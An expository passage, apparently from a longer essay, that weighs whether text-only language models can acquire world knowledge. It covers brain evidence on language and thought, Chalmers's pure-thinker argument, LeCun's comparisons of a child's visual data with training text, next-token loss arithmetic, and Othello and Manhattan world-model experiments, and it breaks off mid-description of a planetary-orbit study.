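Lupyan and colleagues reply that this does not show how the abilities developed. Skills that start out intertwined may separate in the brain with practice. They point out that people who lose language as adults keep their theory of mind, which makes sense if language helps to build the ability and is not needed afterwards. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that the separation is already present in young children, and that some deaf children who grow up without language learn mathematics and causal reasoning, though parts of their reasoning develop late. Lupyan's reply depends on what happens in these brain regions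 between about six months and three years, when children learn their first words. Fedorenko and colleagues say that nobody knows this, because precise scans are so difficult at that age.

Gibson and Piantadosi also co-wrote the Tsimane' paper, which concluded that large exact number concepts "are enabled by language". The two positions are compatible if people need a set of symbols that don't have to be words. Digits are also symbols, and mathematical reasoning does not activate the brain's language regions.

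### Why the brain evidence does not decide what a machine can learn

The scans and the patients show which parts of the brain a person uses to think, but not where the person's knowledge came from. Someone who read years ago that copper conducts electricity, and then lost all language in a stroke, might still refuse to poke a copper wire into a socket. They would be reasoning without words from a fact they learned by reading. Fedorenko and colleagues call language a tremendously useful tool for transmitting knowledge, and doubt that humans could have succeeded as a species without it. A machine that learns from text receives knowledge transmitted this way, however it processes that knowledge internally.

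Another part of their paper helps LeCun more. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that languages are efficient codes, and that ambiguity is useful partly because it lets speakers leave out what listeners already know. If so, writing is efficient *for readers with bodies*, and it will often omit the background that a text-only model lacks, as Browning and LeCun argued. Lupyan's side has to answer that what one writer omits appears elsewhere, in other people's sentences and in the vocabulary itself. This turned out to be largely true of typical colours for the biggest models, but colour is only one property, and the word for it often appears right next to the noun.

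### A prediction that nobody has properly tested

Lupyan and colleagues predict that an AI system trained only on nonlinguistic data should struggle with analogy, sophisticated theory of mind, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. This prediction could prove them wrong, but they report no test of it. A fair test would train a large model on, say, video with no speech, captions or visible writing, then give it analogy and false-belief problems in pictures, so that it would not fail just because it could not understand questions put in words.

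Nobody appears to have run that experiment, though two narrower ones come close. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models trained to fill in gaps in text with models trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences, measuring how well each model's internal activity predicted brain activity during language processing. The weakest text model scored 0.23, and no protein model scored above 0.03. This shows that the text mattered, not just the training task, but the researchers did not test analogy or theory of mind.

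The other experiment does concern theory of mind. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), a network trained only on artificial problems about what one person believes then handled problems about what one person believes about another's beliefs. So a network can take that step without training on internet text. But the designers had built in the concept of belief, whereas a system trained on silent video would have to discover for itself that people have beliefs.

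Models trained on text do well on many such tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief problems, but also describes the complaint that the problems were probably in its training data. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist, therefore had an assistant write forty new ones. Another researcher, Tomer Ullman, then changed small details in such problems, such as by making a bag transparent so that the character could see inside, and models got them wrong. Later researchers found that many of the errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what such details implied. In those cases the model could apparently reason about the character's belief once it had the relevant physical fact, but it had failed to use that fact unprompted.

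### A thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the "sense-thought thesis", which holds that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. If the thesis is true, a text-only model cannot think, however much text it is trained on.

Chalmers describes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses, bodily sensations or mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined an earlier, related case, a floating man who comes into existence in mid-air, sees and touches nothing, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers starts with an easier case, a being that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in that description seems contradictory, and he holds that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible unless something defeats the inference.

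The most serious threat to this case would be a discovery that all real thinking involves some state that requires senses, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Chalmers considers theories of this kind, including theories that concepts consist of sensory experience and theories that thought depends on the body or on action. He finds each plausible as a claim about *some* thoughts but implausible as a claim about all of them. The concept *red* may well involve seeing, but it is much harder to believe that *two* does. He says that this is a brisk overview and that a new discovery could overturn his conclusion.

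A pure thinker could think about logic, causes and laws, and could frame scientific hypotheses. A "pure thinker/talker", which can also receive and produce language, could do much more. Someone who has never met Barack Obama can still think about him after reading about him, because other people's use of his name connects it to him. Chalmers thinks a text-only system could refer to water or to Obama in the same way. This is a direct reply to Bender and Koller's octopus example. On his account, the messages on the cable connect the octopus to coconuts because people who had handled coconuts produced them.

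Chalmers accepts, however, that a being without senses could not fully possess the concepts *red*, *loud* or *painful*. It would be like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physics of colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly and answer questions about it, and still lack something that people with colour vision have. Chalmers says much the same about walking and dancing, and about knowing how to ride a bicycle. He is less sure about space. A being without senses could grasp geometry as mathematics, but perhaps not space as people perceive it.

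Chalmers notes that GPT-4 scored similarly on exams, such as law school tests, with and without image processing. He also argues that if a developer converted all of a multimodal model's image data into text, a powerful text-only model trained on the result should do about as well as the multimodal model on questions in words. If so, the format of text is unlikely to be the obstacle. But people do not write down their photographs pixel by pixel, so the argument leaves open whether the text they have actually written contains enough knowledge of the physical world.

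### Mostly text, plus some experience

An intermediate view between the two camps is that text supplies most of what a system needs and a modest amount of perception or practice supplies the rest. Chalmers comes close to this view at the end of his paper. He cites research by Pavlick and others in which text-only models arranged colours and spatial directions internally in nearly the same pattern as multimodal models. He also reports that brief further training was enough to adapt text-only models' representations for controlling a body. He says one interpretation is that reading gives a model much of the background that practical skill depends on.

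For example, a system can learn from textbooks that a cup on a table starts to slip when the table's acceleration exceeds *μg*, but no text gives the coefficient of friction, *μ*, for this particular cup and table. Suppose a robot speeds up the table gradually and its camera sees the cup slip at 2.9 metres per second squared. Dividing by 9.8 gives a *μ* of about 0.3. The robot can then predict that if someone tilts the table instead, the cup will begin to slide at about 17 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.3. It can do this from one observation, without ever having seen the table tilted, because people had already worked out the relation and written it down. A robot that had read nothing would need to try many pushes and tilts to discover that relation.

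The intermediate view differs from LeCun's on how much experience a system needs and whether it should come before reading. LeCun would start with watching. On the intermediate view, a system can read first and then needs only enough experience to connect what it has read to particular objects and movements. An experimenter could compare the two views by giving the same robot tasks to two models, identical except that only one had trained on text, and counting how many attempts each needed. If the text-trained model needed only a few attempts fewer, the intermediate view would be wrong about how much text contributes.

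## How much data the senses supply compared with text

LeCun wants machines to start by watching, partly because of the amount of data vision supplies. He argues that by the age of four, a child has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. He presented the figures in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast and in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He has since changed several of them, and the child's total is now only slightly larger than the model's.

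### Two versions of the calculation

In the 2024 version of LeCun's comparison, a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. Someone reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. About 2 million nerve fibres run from the two eyes to the brain, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 megabytes a second. Over four years that is about 1,150 terabytes, which LeCun gave as 50 times the text. On these figures, after about 280 waking hours, in its first month, a baby has received more data than the model's training text contains.

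The slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), have more text and a much slower optic nerve:

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
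| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total visual data | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Visual data divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

LeCun gave nearly the same figures in an interview clip that Yang (2026) describes in a Chinese report for DoNews. He put the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes, and rounded both totals to about 100 terabytes. The ratio of sensory data to text has fallen 45-fold since 2024, by a factor of 10 because of a lower data rate for the nerve fibres and by a factor of 4.5 because of a larger estimate for the text. The slides contain no explanation for the lower nerve rate.

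LeCun still concluded that training on text alone will not produce human-level AI. But a ratio of 1.3 doesn't suggest, as a 58-fold gap did, that the model simply hasn't had enough data. By LeCun's method, the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's larger V4 model come to 99 terabytes, about as much data as a four-year-old has taken in. If the number of bytes were what mattered, the model should know about as much as the child. To keep his conclusion, LeCun has to argue that visual bytes teach things that text bytes don't, which may well be true, but his calculation is not evidence for it.

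Two smaller points still hold. First, text is running out. LeCun's 20 to 30 trillion tokens are nearly all the text publicly available, whereas people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every thirty minutes. Second, children need very little language. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high estimate of 105 million words for what a child hears in four years, and the model in LeCun's 2025 slides was trained on about 190,000 times as many. What the child sees could make up the difference, but so could the inborn abilities that Tenenbaum proposes or a better way of learning.

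### The result depends on where one measures

LeCun counts data in the optic nerve. By then the eye has already discarded a great deal, and the brain goes on to discard more. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can send 1.6 gigabits a second, while its optic nerve carries 100 megabits at most. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, has far lower figures: a million bits a second leave the retina, and only ten thousand reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. Over the same 57.6 million seconds, these rates give very different totals:

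| Point of measurement | Megabytes per second | Terabytes in four years | Multiple of 90 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, both eyes (Zheng and Meister) | 400 | 23,000 | 256 |
| Optic nerves, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 25 | 1,440 | 16 |
| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 20 | 1,150 | 13 |
| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2025) | 2 | 115 | 1.3 |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 0.125 | 7.2 | 0.08 |
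| Arrival in visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 0.00125 | 0.07 | 0.0008 |

On the podcast, LeCun described his total as the information that had reached the child's visual cortex. If the last row is right, the amount that reached it is less than a thousandth of the amount in the text.

*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) calculates how much data a child would have to take in each second to match a model's training data. For Meta's 65-billion-weight Llama model, the rate was 474 kilobits a second over three years. The same calculation for the 90 terabytes in LeCun's 2025 slides, spread over four years, gives 12.5 megabits a second. LeCun's estimate of what a child takes in, 2 megabytes (16 megabits) a second, is only slightly higher, and the next increase in training data could push the required rate above it.

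### Bytes and useful information

Fridman raised a more basic objection on the podcast, that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more information than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that the world is much richer than anything people can express in language, and that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though a simulated one would do. The world seems undeniably richer than text, but text may still contain enough for general intelligence.

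A video file can contain many bytes but little information. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes up about 187 megabytes a second. A high-quality YouTube stream needs about 8 million bits, or one megabyte, a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Compression can remove more than 99% of the data mainly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, though it also drops details that viewers won't miss. A minute of uncompressed video of a cup on a motionless table takes up 11 gigabytes, while the sentence "Nobody touched the cup." uses 23 bytes to describe nearly everything that happened.

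Text reaches the learner after somebody has made this kind of selection. A writer saw something, decided what mattered and left out the rest.

Text is redundant too, although less so. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* explains that a letter picked at random from the alphabet carries 4.7 bits, but a letter in English text carries only about 1.3, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Zheng and Meister use one bit per character and five characters per word. At that rate, the 20 trillion words in LeCun's 2025 slides contain 12.5 terabytes of information rather than 90. A fair comparison would require compressing the visual data just as thoroughly, and nobody knows how small it would become.

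Even a perfectly compressed file may contain nothing worth learning. The static on an untuned television is so random that no program can compress it, so in the mathematical sense it is full of information, yet a child who watched it for four years would learn nothing about physical objects. Ordinary scenes also contain unpredictable detail. On the podcast, LeCun gave the example of a camera panning around a room, where no system could predict the texture of the carpet. JEPA drops such detail, so LeCun would want a machine to discard many of the bytes he counts in the child's visual input.

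LeCun answers the complaint about near-identical frames well by pointing out that self-supervised learning exploits redundancy. A system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another can learn only if the parts are related, and redundancy is that relation. When someone in a video pushes a table with a cup on it, the pixels showing the cup and the tabletop shift together. Compression software can save space by storing one shift for both, and a learner can use the same pattern to discover that the cup moves with the table. Without any redundancy, the file would look like static, and a learner could not predict any part of it from the rest.

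Redundant data can be valuable, but its value doesn't grow in proportion to its size. The thousandth video of somebody moving a table adds little to the first hundred. Redundancy also helps machines learn from text, since next-token prediction works only because English is so predictable. But a machine has to be able to use the redundancy, and LeCun says in his conversation with Manyika that this has proved much harder with video than with text.

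### People born blind

People born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, so the volume of visual data does not explain human intelligence. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 280 million bits a second for vision and 30,000 for hearing, so a blind child lacks a channel with more than 9,000 times the capacity of the ears. Four years of hearing at 30,000 bits a second come to about 0.2 terabytes, roughly 1/400 of the model's text.

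*Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, an online forum post, gives a rough upper estimate of 159 petabytes of data from all the senses over thirty years, including 153 from vision. By these figures, someone born blind receives 96% less sensory data, yet their intelligence is not reduced by anywhere near that much.

The usual reply is that blind people still have touch, hearing and movement. A blind child can push a table, feel a cup on it start to slide and hear it break. Touch may even supply a lot of data by LeCun's standards, since the forum estimate for it is 5 megabytes a second, more than twice his latest figure for the eyes. The reply is correct, but blindness still shows that vision isn't necessary and that intelligence doesn't rise and fall with the number of bytes. It doesn't show that a mind could do without senses altogether, because even a person born deaf and blind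 can touch, smell and move.

But this reply depends on the child being able to act and feel the result, not on how much data the senses supply. A few minutes with a table might be enough for that. Blind people also learn a great deal about the visible world, including its colours, from what others tell them.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, compared how fast the senses take in information with how fast people use it. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit per character. The cones in one eye supply information roughly 100 million times as fast. A record-holder solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded after studying it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying the right one takes 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. Rates for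 other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

By one estimate, a person who absorbed information at the pace of a memory champion, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The model's 90 terabytes are more than 20,000 times that. If this is the right way to count, humans learn from very little data compared with the model.

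The estimate is good evidence that most of what reaches the eye never affects what a person does in tasks like these, but it is much weaker evidence about physical skill. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts only choices that change the result of the task. It includes deciding which face of the cube to turn, but not placing the fingers, steadying the grip or correcting by touch, and it omits the force of a typist's keystroke. The estimate therefore leaves out most of what someone needs to push a table across a room without spilling the coffee. Zheng and Meister also exclude activities such as dancing, for which they see no clear way to define an information rate.

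People may also learn from what they see without noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself as a result. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that fact perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes are just as simple, because they are much the same in every part of the visual field. But a range of angles is unusually easy to learn. Learning how water, string and crockery behave presumably takes far more than 2 bits, and the experiment doesn't show how much more. Zheng and Meister accept that unnoticed experience could in principle get around the limit, though they know of no convincing account of how.

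The unused bits aren't necessarily wasted either. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister describes a driver whose eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer. Each glance requires a different ten bits, so the eyes have to keep far more available than the driver uses at any moment. A reader gets only the bits that a writer picked out, which is enough for some purposes. For example, Zheng and Meister suggest helping blind people with a computer that names the objects and people nearby aloud and says where they are. This works because the listener, unlike a text-only model, already knows from experience what a doorway is.

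### What a count of bytes can establish

The size of a body of text limits how much knowledge it can contain. If physical common sense took up 200 terabytes, 90 terabytes of text could not contain it. Nobody knows how much it takes up, but Zheng and Meister offer two bounds on everything a person knows. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, which could store some 50 terabytes at 5 bits each. The genome and a century of experience together would supply only about 5 gigabytes. The text compresses to 12.5 terabytes, which is less than the first bound but 2,500 times the second. If the second is even roughly right, any physical knowledge missing from the text is missing for some reason other than lack of space.

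A dataset can be large enough to hold this knowledge without containing it, as ninety terabytes of restaurant reviews would be. For the cup on the table, one second of the right video or one sentence from somebody who watched it happen would be enough, while a petabyte of either on another subject might not help at all.

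## Whether predicting the next word perfectly requires modelling the world

In pretraining, a text-only model is trained only to predict the next token. Even if the written record contains enough information about cups, tables and friction, the model might become good at prediction without learning anything about them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known argument that a model could not do this.

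### The last word of a detective novel

Sutskever gave the argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, recorded in March 2023, the day after the launch of GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit. The next word is that name, and a reader who has understood the clues is more likely to predict it. Sutskever concludes that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands. He calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network that predicts text well learns a compressed representation of whatever produced it.

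He put it more strongly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". In a talk transcribed by Stanford eCorner (2023), he said prediction is how one can "operationalize" understanding, which is otherwise hard to define.

The detective novel is a weak example for physical knowledge because its crime is fictional. The novelist decided who did it, so the network has to infer the novelist's plan, and it can do this partly from the conventions of the genre. For example, the culprit is seldom the first person the police suspect. A network that had learned a few such conventions could predict the culprit better than chance without analysing the alibis.

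*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives better examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was asking whether a system that trains on human writing can only become as intelligent as the writers. He supposes that the internet contains a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a system that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. He also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, where the process behind the next word can be physical. If an engineer writes that a steel beam broke at 41 kilonewtons, the steel determined the number, and knowing the engineer's prose style is little help in predicting it.

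These examples show what a perfect score would require, but not that training produces a system that achieves one. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factor large numbers. One commenter on the essay objects that its title describes what the systems *are*, while the argument concerns only the task they are trained on.

### What the training loss rewards

The mathematics of training makes the claim about a perfect score exact. Let *p*(*x*|*c*) be the true probability that token *x* follows context *c* in the training text, and *q*(*x*|*c*) the probability the model gives it. When *x* turns out to be the next token, the model's loss is −log₂ *q*(*x*|*c*) bits. A probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one quarter costs two. For a given context, the expected loss is

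−Σ *p* log₂ *q* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* + Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*),

where each sum runs over all possible next tokens. The term −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the writers are, and no model can reduce it. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Shwartz and Choi used, is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The lowest possible loss therefore goes to a model whose probabilities match the true ones in every context that occurs.

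A lookup table could in principle predict the next word perfectly by listing every context with its probabilities. But even for TypewriterLM's vocabulary and context length, the number of rows would have about 37,000 digits. A real network has to calculate its probabilities from something far more compact, which Sutskever claims will be a model of the world.

### Worlds that text can and cannot tell apart

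How much a perfect predictor must know about the world depends on how the world affects what people write. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, describe this with a simple model. Each writer has beliefs about how things are, which they call a world, *w*, and writes accordingly. The language model sees only the text, so the probability of a text *z* is an average over worlds:

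*p*(*z*) = Σ *P*(*w*) *p*(*z*|*w*).

It follows from the rules of probability that the best prediction of the next token is also an average,

*p*(*x*|*c*) = Σ *P*(*w*|*c*) *p*(*x*|*c*,*w*), where *P*(*w*|*c*) is proportional to *P*(*w*) *p*(*c*|*w*).

So a perfect predictor assigns probabilities as if it weighted each world by how well that world explains the text so far, then worked out what a writer in each world would say next. In one of Merrill and colleagues' examples, a text begins "We swung our swords." A Viking hero is more likely to have written that than someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit, so the hero's world gets more weight. Since these worlds consist of writers' beliefs, a perfect predictor would also reproduce the writers' errors.

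Suppose there are two worlds. In Grip, objects stay on a table when someone moves it. In Slip, tabletops are so slick that things usually slide off. No writer in either world states the rule, but a learner can infer it from reports that don't mention a fall. When people write about moving a table, they mention something falling off 2% of the time in Grip and 60% of the time in Slip. A learner that starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely reads, "We moved the table to the window and sat down to eat." A report that mentions no fall has a probability of 0.98 in Grip and 0.40 in Slip, so the odds become 2.45 to 1 in favour of Grip. After five such reports, the odds are 2.45⁵, or about 88, to 1, and the learner's estimate of the chance that the next report will mention a fall has dropped from 31% to 2.6%.

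Now add a third world, Shrug, where things slide off just as often as in Slip but people find it too dull to mention, so that falls appear in only 2% of reports. By Bayes' rule, for any two worlds,

*P*(*w*₁|*c*) / *P*(*w*₂|*c*) = [*P*(*w*₁) / *P*(*w*₂)] × [*p*(*c*|*w*₁) / *p*(*c*|*w*₂)].

For Grip and Shrug, the last fraction is always 1, so no number of reports changes the odds between them. A model that confuses the two worlds has the same loss as one that doesn't. Training on next-token prediction therefore can't distinguish worlds that produce the same text with the same probabilities.

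This is an extreme case of reporting bias, but the limit applies only if everything people write is the same in both worlds. The inhabitants of Shrug would buy more crockery. Their furniture catalogues would advertise tables with raised edges, and their etiquette books might tell guests to lift their cups before anyone moves the table. A good enough learner could use any of these differences to tell Shrug from Grip. To use the limit to argue that text is insufficient, a critic needs a physical fact that doesn't affect anything people write.

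Some facts about the world can't be learned from text alone, though they tend to be odd. In a complete mirror image of our world, with its laws of physics mirrored too, every book would contain the same words as it does in ours. A model therefore couldn't learn from text which side of the body "left" refers to, though it could from a single labelled photograph.

### How little a rare fact is worth

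A model may fail to learn a fact even if the text contains evidence of it, because real models never reach the minimum loss. Suppose that knowing how cups slide on tables matters for one token in ten million, and raises the probability the model gives the correct token from 0.3 to 0.6. This lowers the loss on that token by log₂(0.6/0.3), or one bit, but the average loss over the whole text by only 0.0000001 bits per token.

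*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports training an ordinary language model with 1.3 billion weights. The model's average loss on educational web pages works out at about 3.4 bits per token. Learning about cups would reduce that by one part in 34 million. The largest batches used for DeepSeek-V4 contain 94.4 million tokens, and knowing about cups would improve the prediction of only about nine of them. A punctuation habit that saves a hundredth of a bit on one token in twenty would reduce the average loss 5,000 times as much.

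The same arithmetic applies to the detective novel. With eight equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit reduces the prediction loss by at most three bits. At 3.4 bits per token, the total loss over a novel of 130,000 tokens is about 440,000 bits. A network could therefore predict detective fiction very well without ever working out who the culprit is.

Learning a general principle improves prediction more than learning an isolated fact. Friction also matters for trays, carts, tyres, knots and ships' cabins. If a thousand such situations each come up as rarely as the cup, a network that has learned one rule for all of them predicts better on one token in ten thousand. Larger models can also learn rarer things, which may be why only the biggest text models learned the typical colours of objects. Sutskever made a similar point in the conversation with Huang. He said that text and vision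 have something like an "exchange rate", so that what is hard to learn about the world from a few billion words may become easier with trillions.

### Proofs about meaning

Two theoretical papers led by William Merrill examine how much meaning a perfect learner could get from text. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the reply to Bender and Koller about unit tests in computer code. It considers a learner that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than real text would provide.

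This learner can succeed if an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as 2+6 does in arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals the expression. Expressions with the same value lead it to the same string, so that string's position in the order can represent their meaning.

The learner can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of short Python programs that check whether a number *n* is below a secret limit *M*, which may be infinite. The learner can try as many values of *n* as it likes, but it has to stop eventually. If it stops at 1,000 and every value so far was below *M*, it can't tell whether *M* is 1,001 or infinite.

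This is less damaging to the case for text than it sounds. A physicist who has tested a law of gravity at ten thousand distances can't rule out that it fails at a greater one, but we still say that physicists understand gravity. The proof also counts a single error as failure. If *n* has an upper bound, the learner can find *M* quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues don't strongly claim that the result carries over to natural language, though they expect language to be harder to understand than code.

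The 2022 paper's result, which concerns entailment, is more positive. Sentence *x* entails sentence *y* if *y* is true in every world where *x* is true, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat." Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen first imagine speakers who pick true sentences at random. They prove that, in these speakers' text, *x* entails *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*), meaning that a speaker who has said *x* is as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x*. If *x* could be true while *y* was false, some speakers who had said *x* could not add *y*, so *y* would be less likely than a repeat of *x*.

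Real speakers try to be informative without wasting words. For speakers like that, the condition becomes

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of the text. If *x* already implies *y*, then adding *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice. An ideal language model would have all four probabilities, so anyone could read the entailments off it. Estimating them by counting sentences is another matter. For four-word sentences it would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and for ten-word sentences about ten million times as many.

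Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried this on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* A similar test on the models' probabilities detected entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) well above chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. The researchers traced the error to the theory's assumption that writers avoid redundancy. If people repeat themselves more than the theory assumed, that may also help a machine that learns from their writing, since some of what they repeat will be obvious.

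Entailment relates sentences to each other, not to objects, so none of this gives Bender and Koller's octopus the kind of meaning they had in mind. Entailment matters more for practical knowledge. If every world that people believe in obeys ordinary physics, then "She carried the sealed box into the garden with the cup inside" entails "The cup went into the garden," and a perfect predictor's probabilities would reflect that entailment.

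### Othello from a list of moves

To test whether real networks recover the process behind their data, researchers need data from a process they know completely. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves written as square names, without ever giving it the rules or showing it a board.

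One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to identify each square as empty, black or white. The probes misidentified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they read a network with random weights. The researchers then changed the internal activity to represent a slightly different board. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the representation and not just storing it.

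Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the board is easier to read from the network if the probe classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour. But another group concluded that the network works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, instead of a single procedure.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the Othello networks differently. The same moves in a different order can lead to the same board, and a network that tracks the board should then predict the same legal next moves. The network trained on random games mostly passed this test. A version trained on championship games failed it for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves, it immediately began making illegal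 ones. Good players rarely make strange moves, so their games contain little information about what happens after one.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Othello moves, then trained them further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all they had originally been trained to do.

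Even so, the networks had learned a good deal from that training. In another of the paper's tests, networks had to identify which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same design without that training.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) also explain how a model can predict almost perfectly without tracking the state of the system it is predicting. Imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a one-in-seven chance suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. The researchers prove that a model has completely recovered a system's rules if it is exactly right about which tokens can come next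 for every possible sequence, but the Connect Four program shows that being almost always right does not guarantee this.

Their main experiment used the street map of Manhattan, simplified to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. Then they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million "noisy" routes, and a third on 91 million random walks. The noisy routes were the shortest ones after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic.

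All three networks did very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. The researchers then checked whether a network allowed the same onward routes when two trips with the same destination reached the same intersection in different ways. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours around roadworks.

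| Training routes | Same-corner score (1 is perfect) | Valid trips, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors in the routes could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

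The kind of route seems to have mattered more than the number of routes. The network trained on noisy shortest routes had over ten times as many examples as the one trained on shortest routes, but coped slightly worse with detours. Random walks reveal more of the map because they include streets that no sensible driver would choose. Ordinary writing is probably partly like random walks and partly like shortest routes. It describes many accidents and failed experiments, which are useful in the way random walks are, but it rarely describes actions that nobody has a reason to try.

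Some of the trouble also came from too little training. Teoh and colleagues found that performance had not levelled off after one pass through the random-walk data, which was all the original study used. After six passes, their ordinary next-token network completed 85% of trips with detours at 75% of turns, and its same-corner score was 0.65. Training a network to also predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 95% and 0.71. The two studies' setups differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that next-token prediction recovers more of the map with more training and that a different objective recovers more still. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the shortest routes to test another such method, predicting several tokens at a time.

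### Planets without gravity

In their main experiment in 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them.

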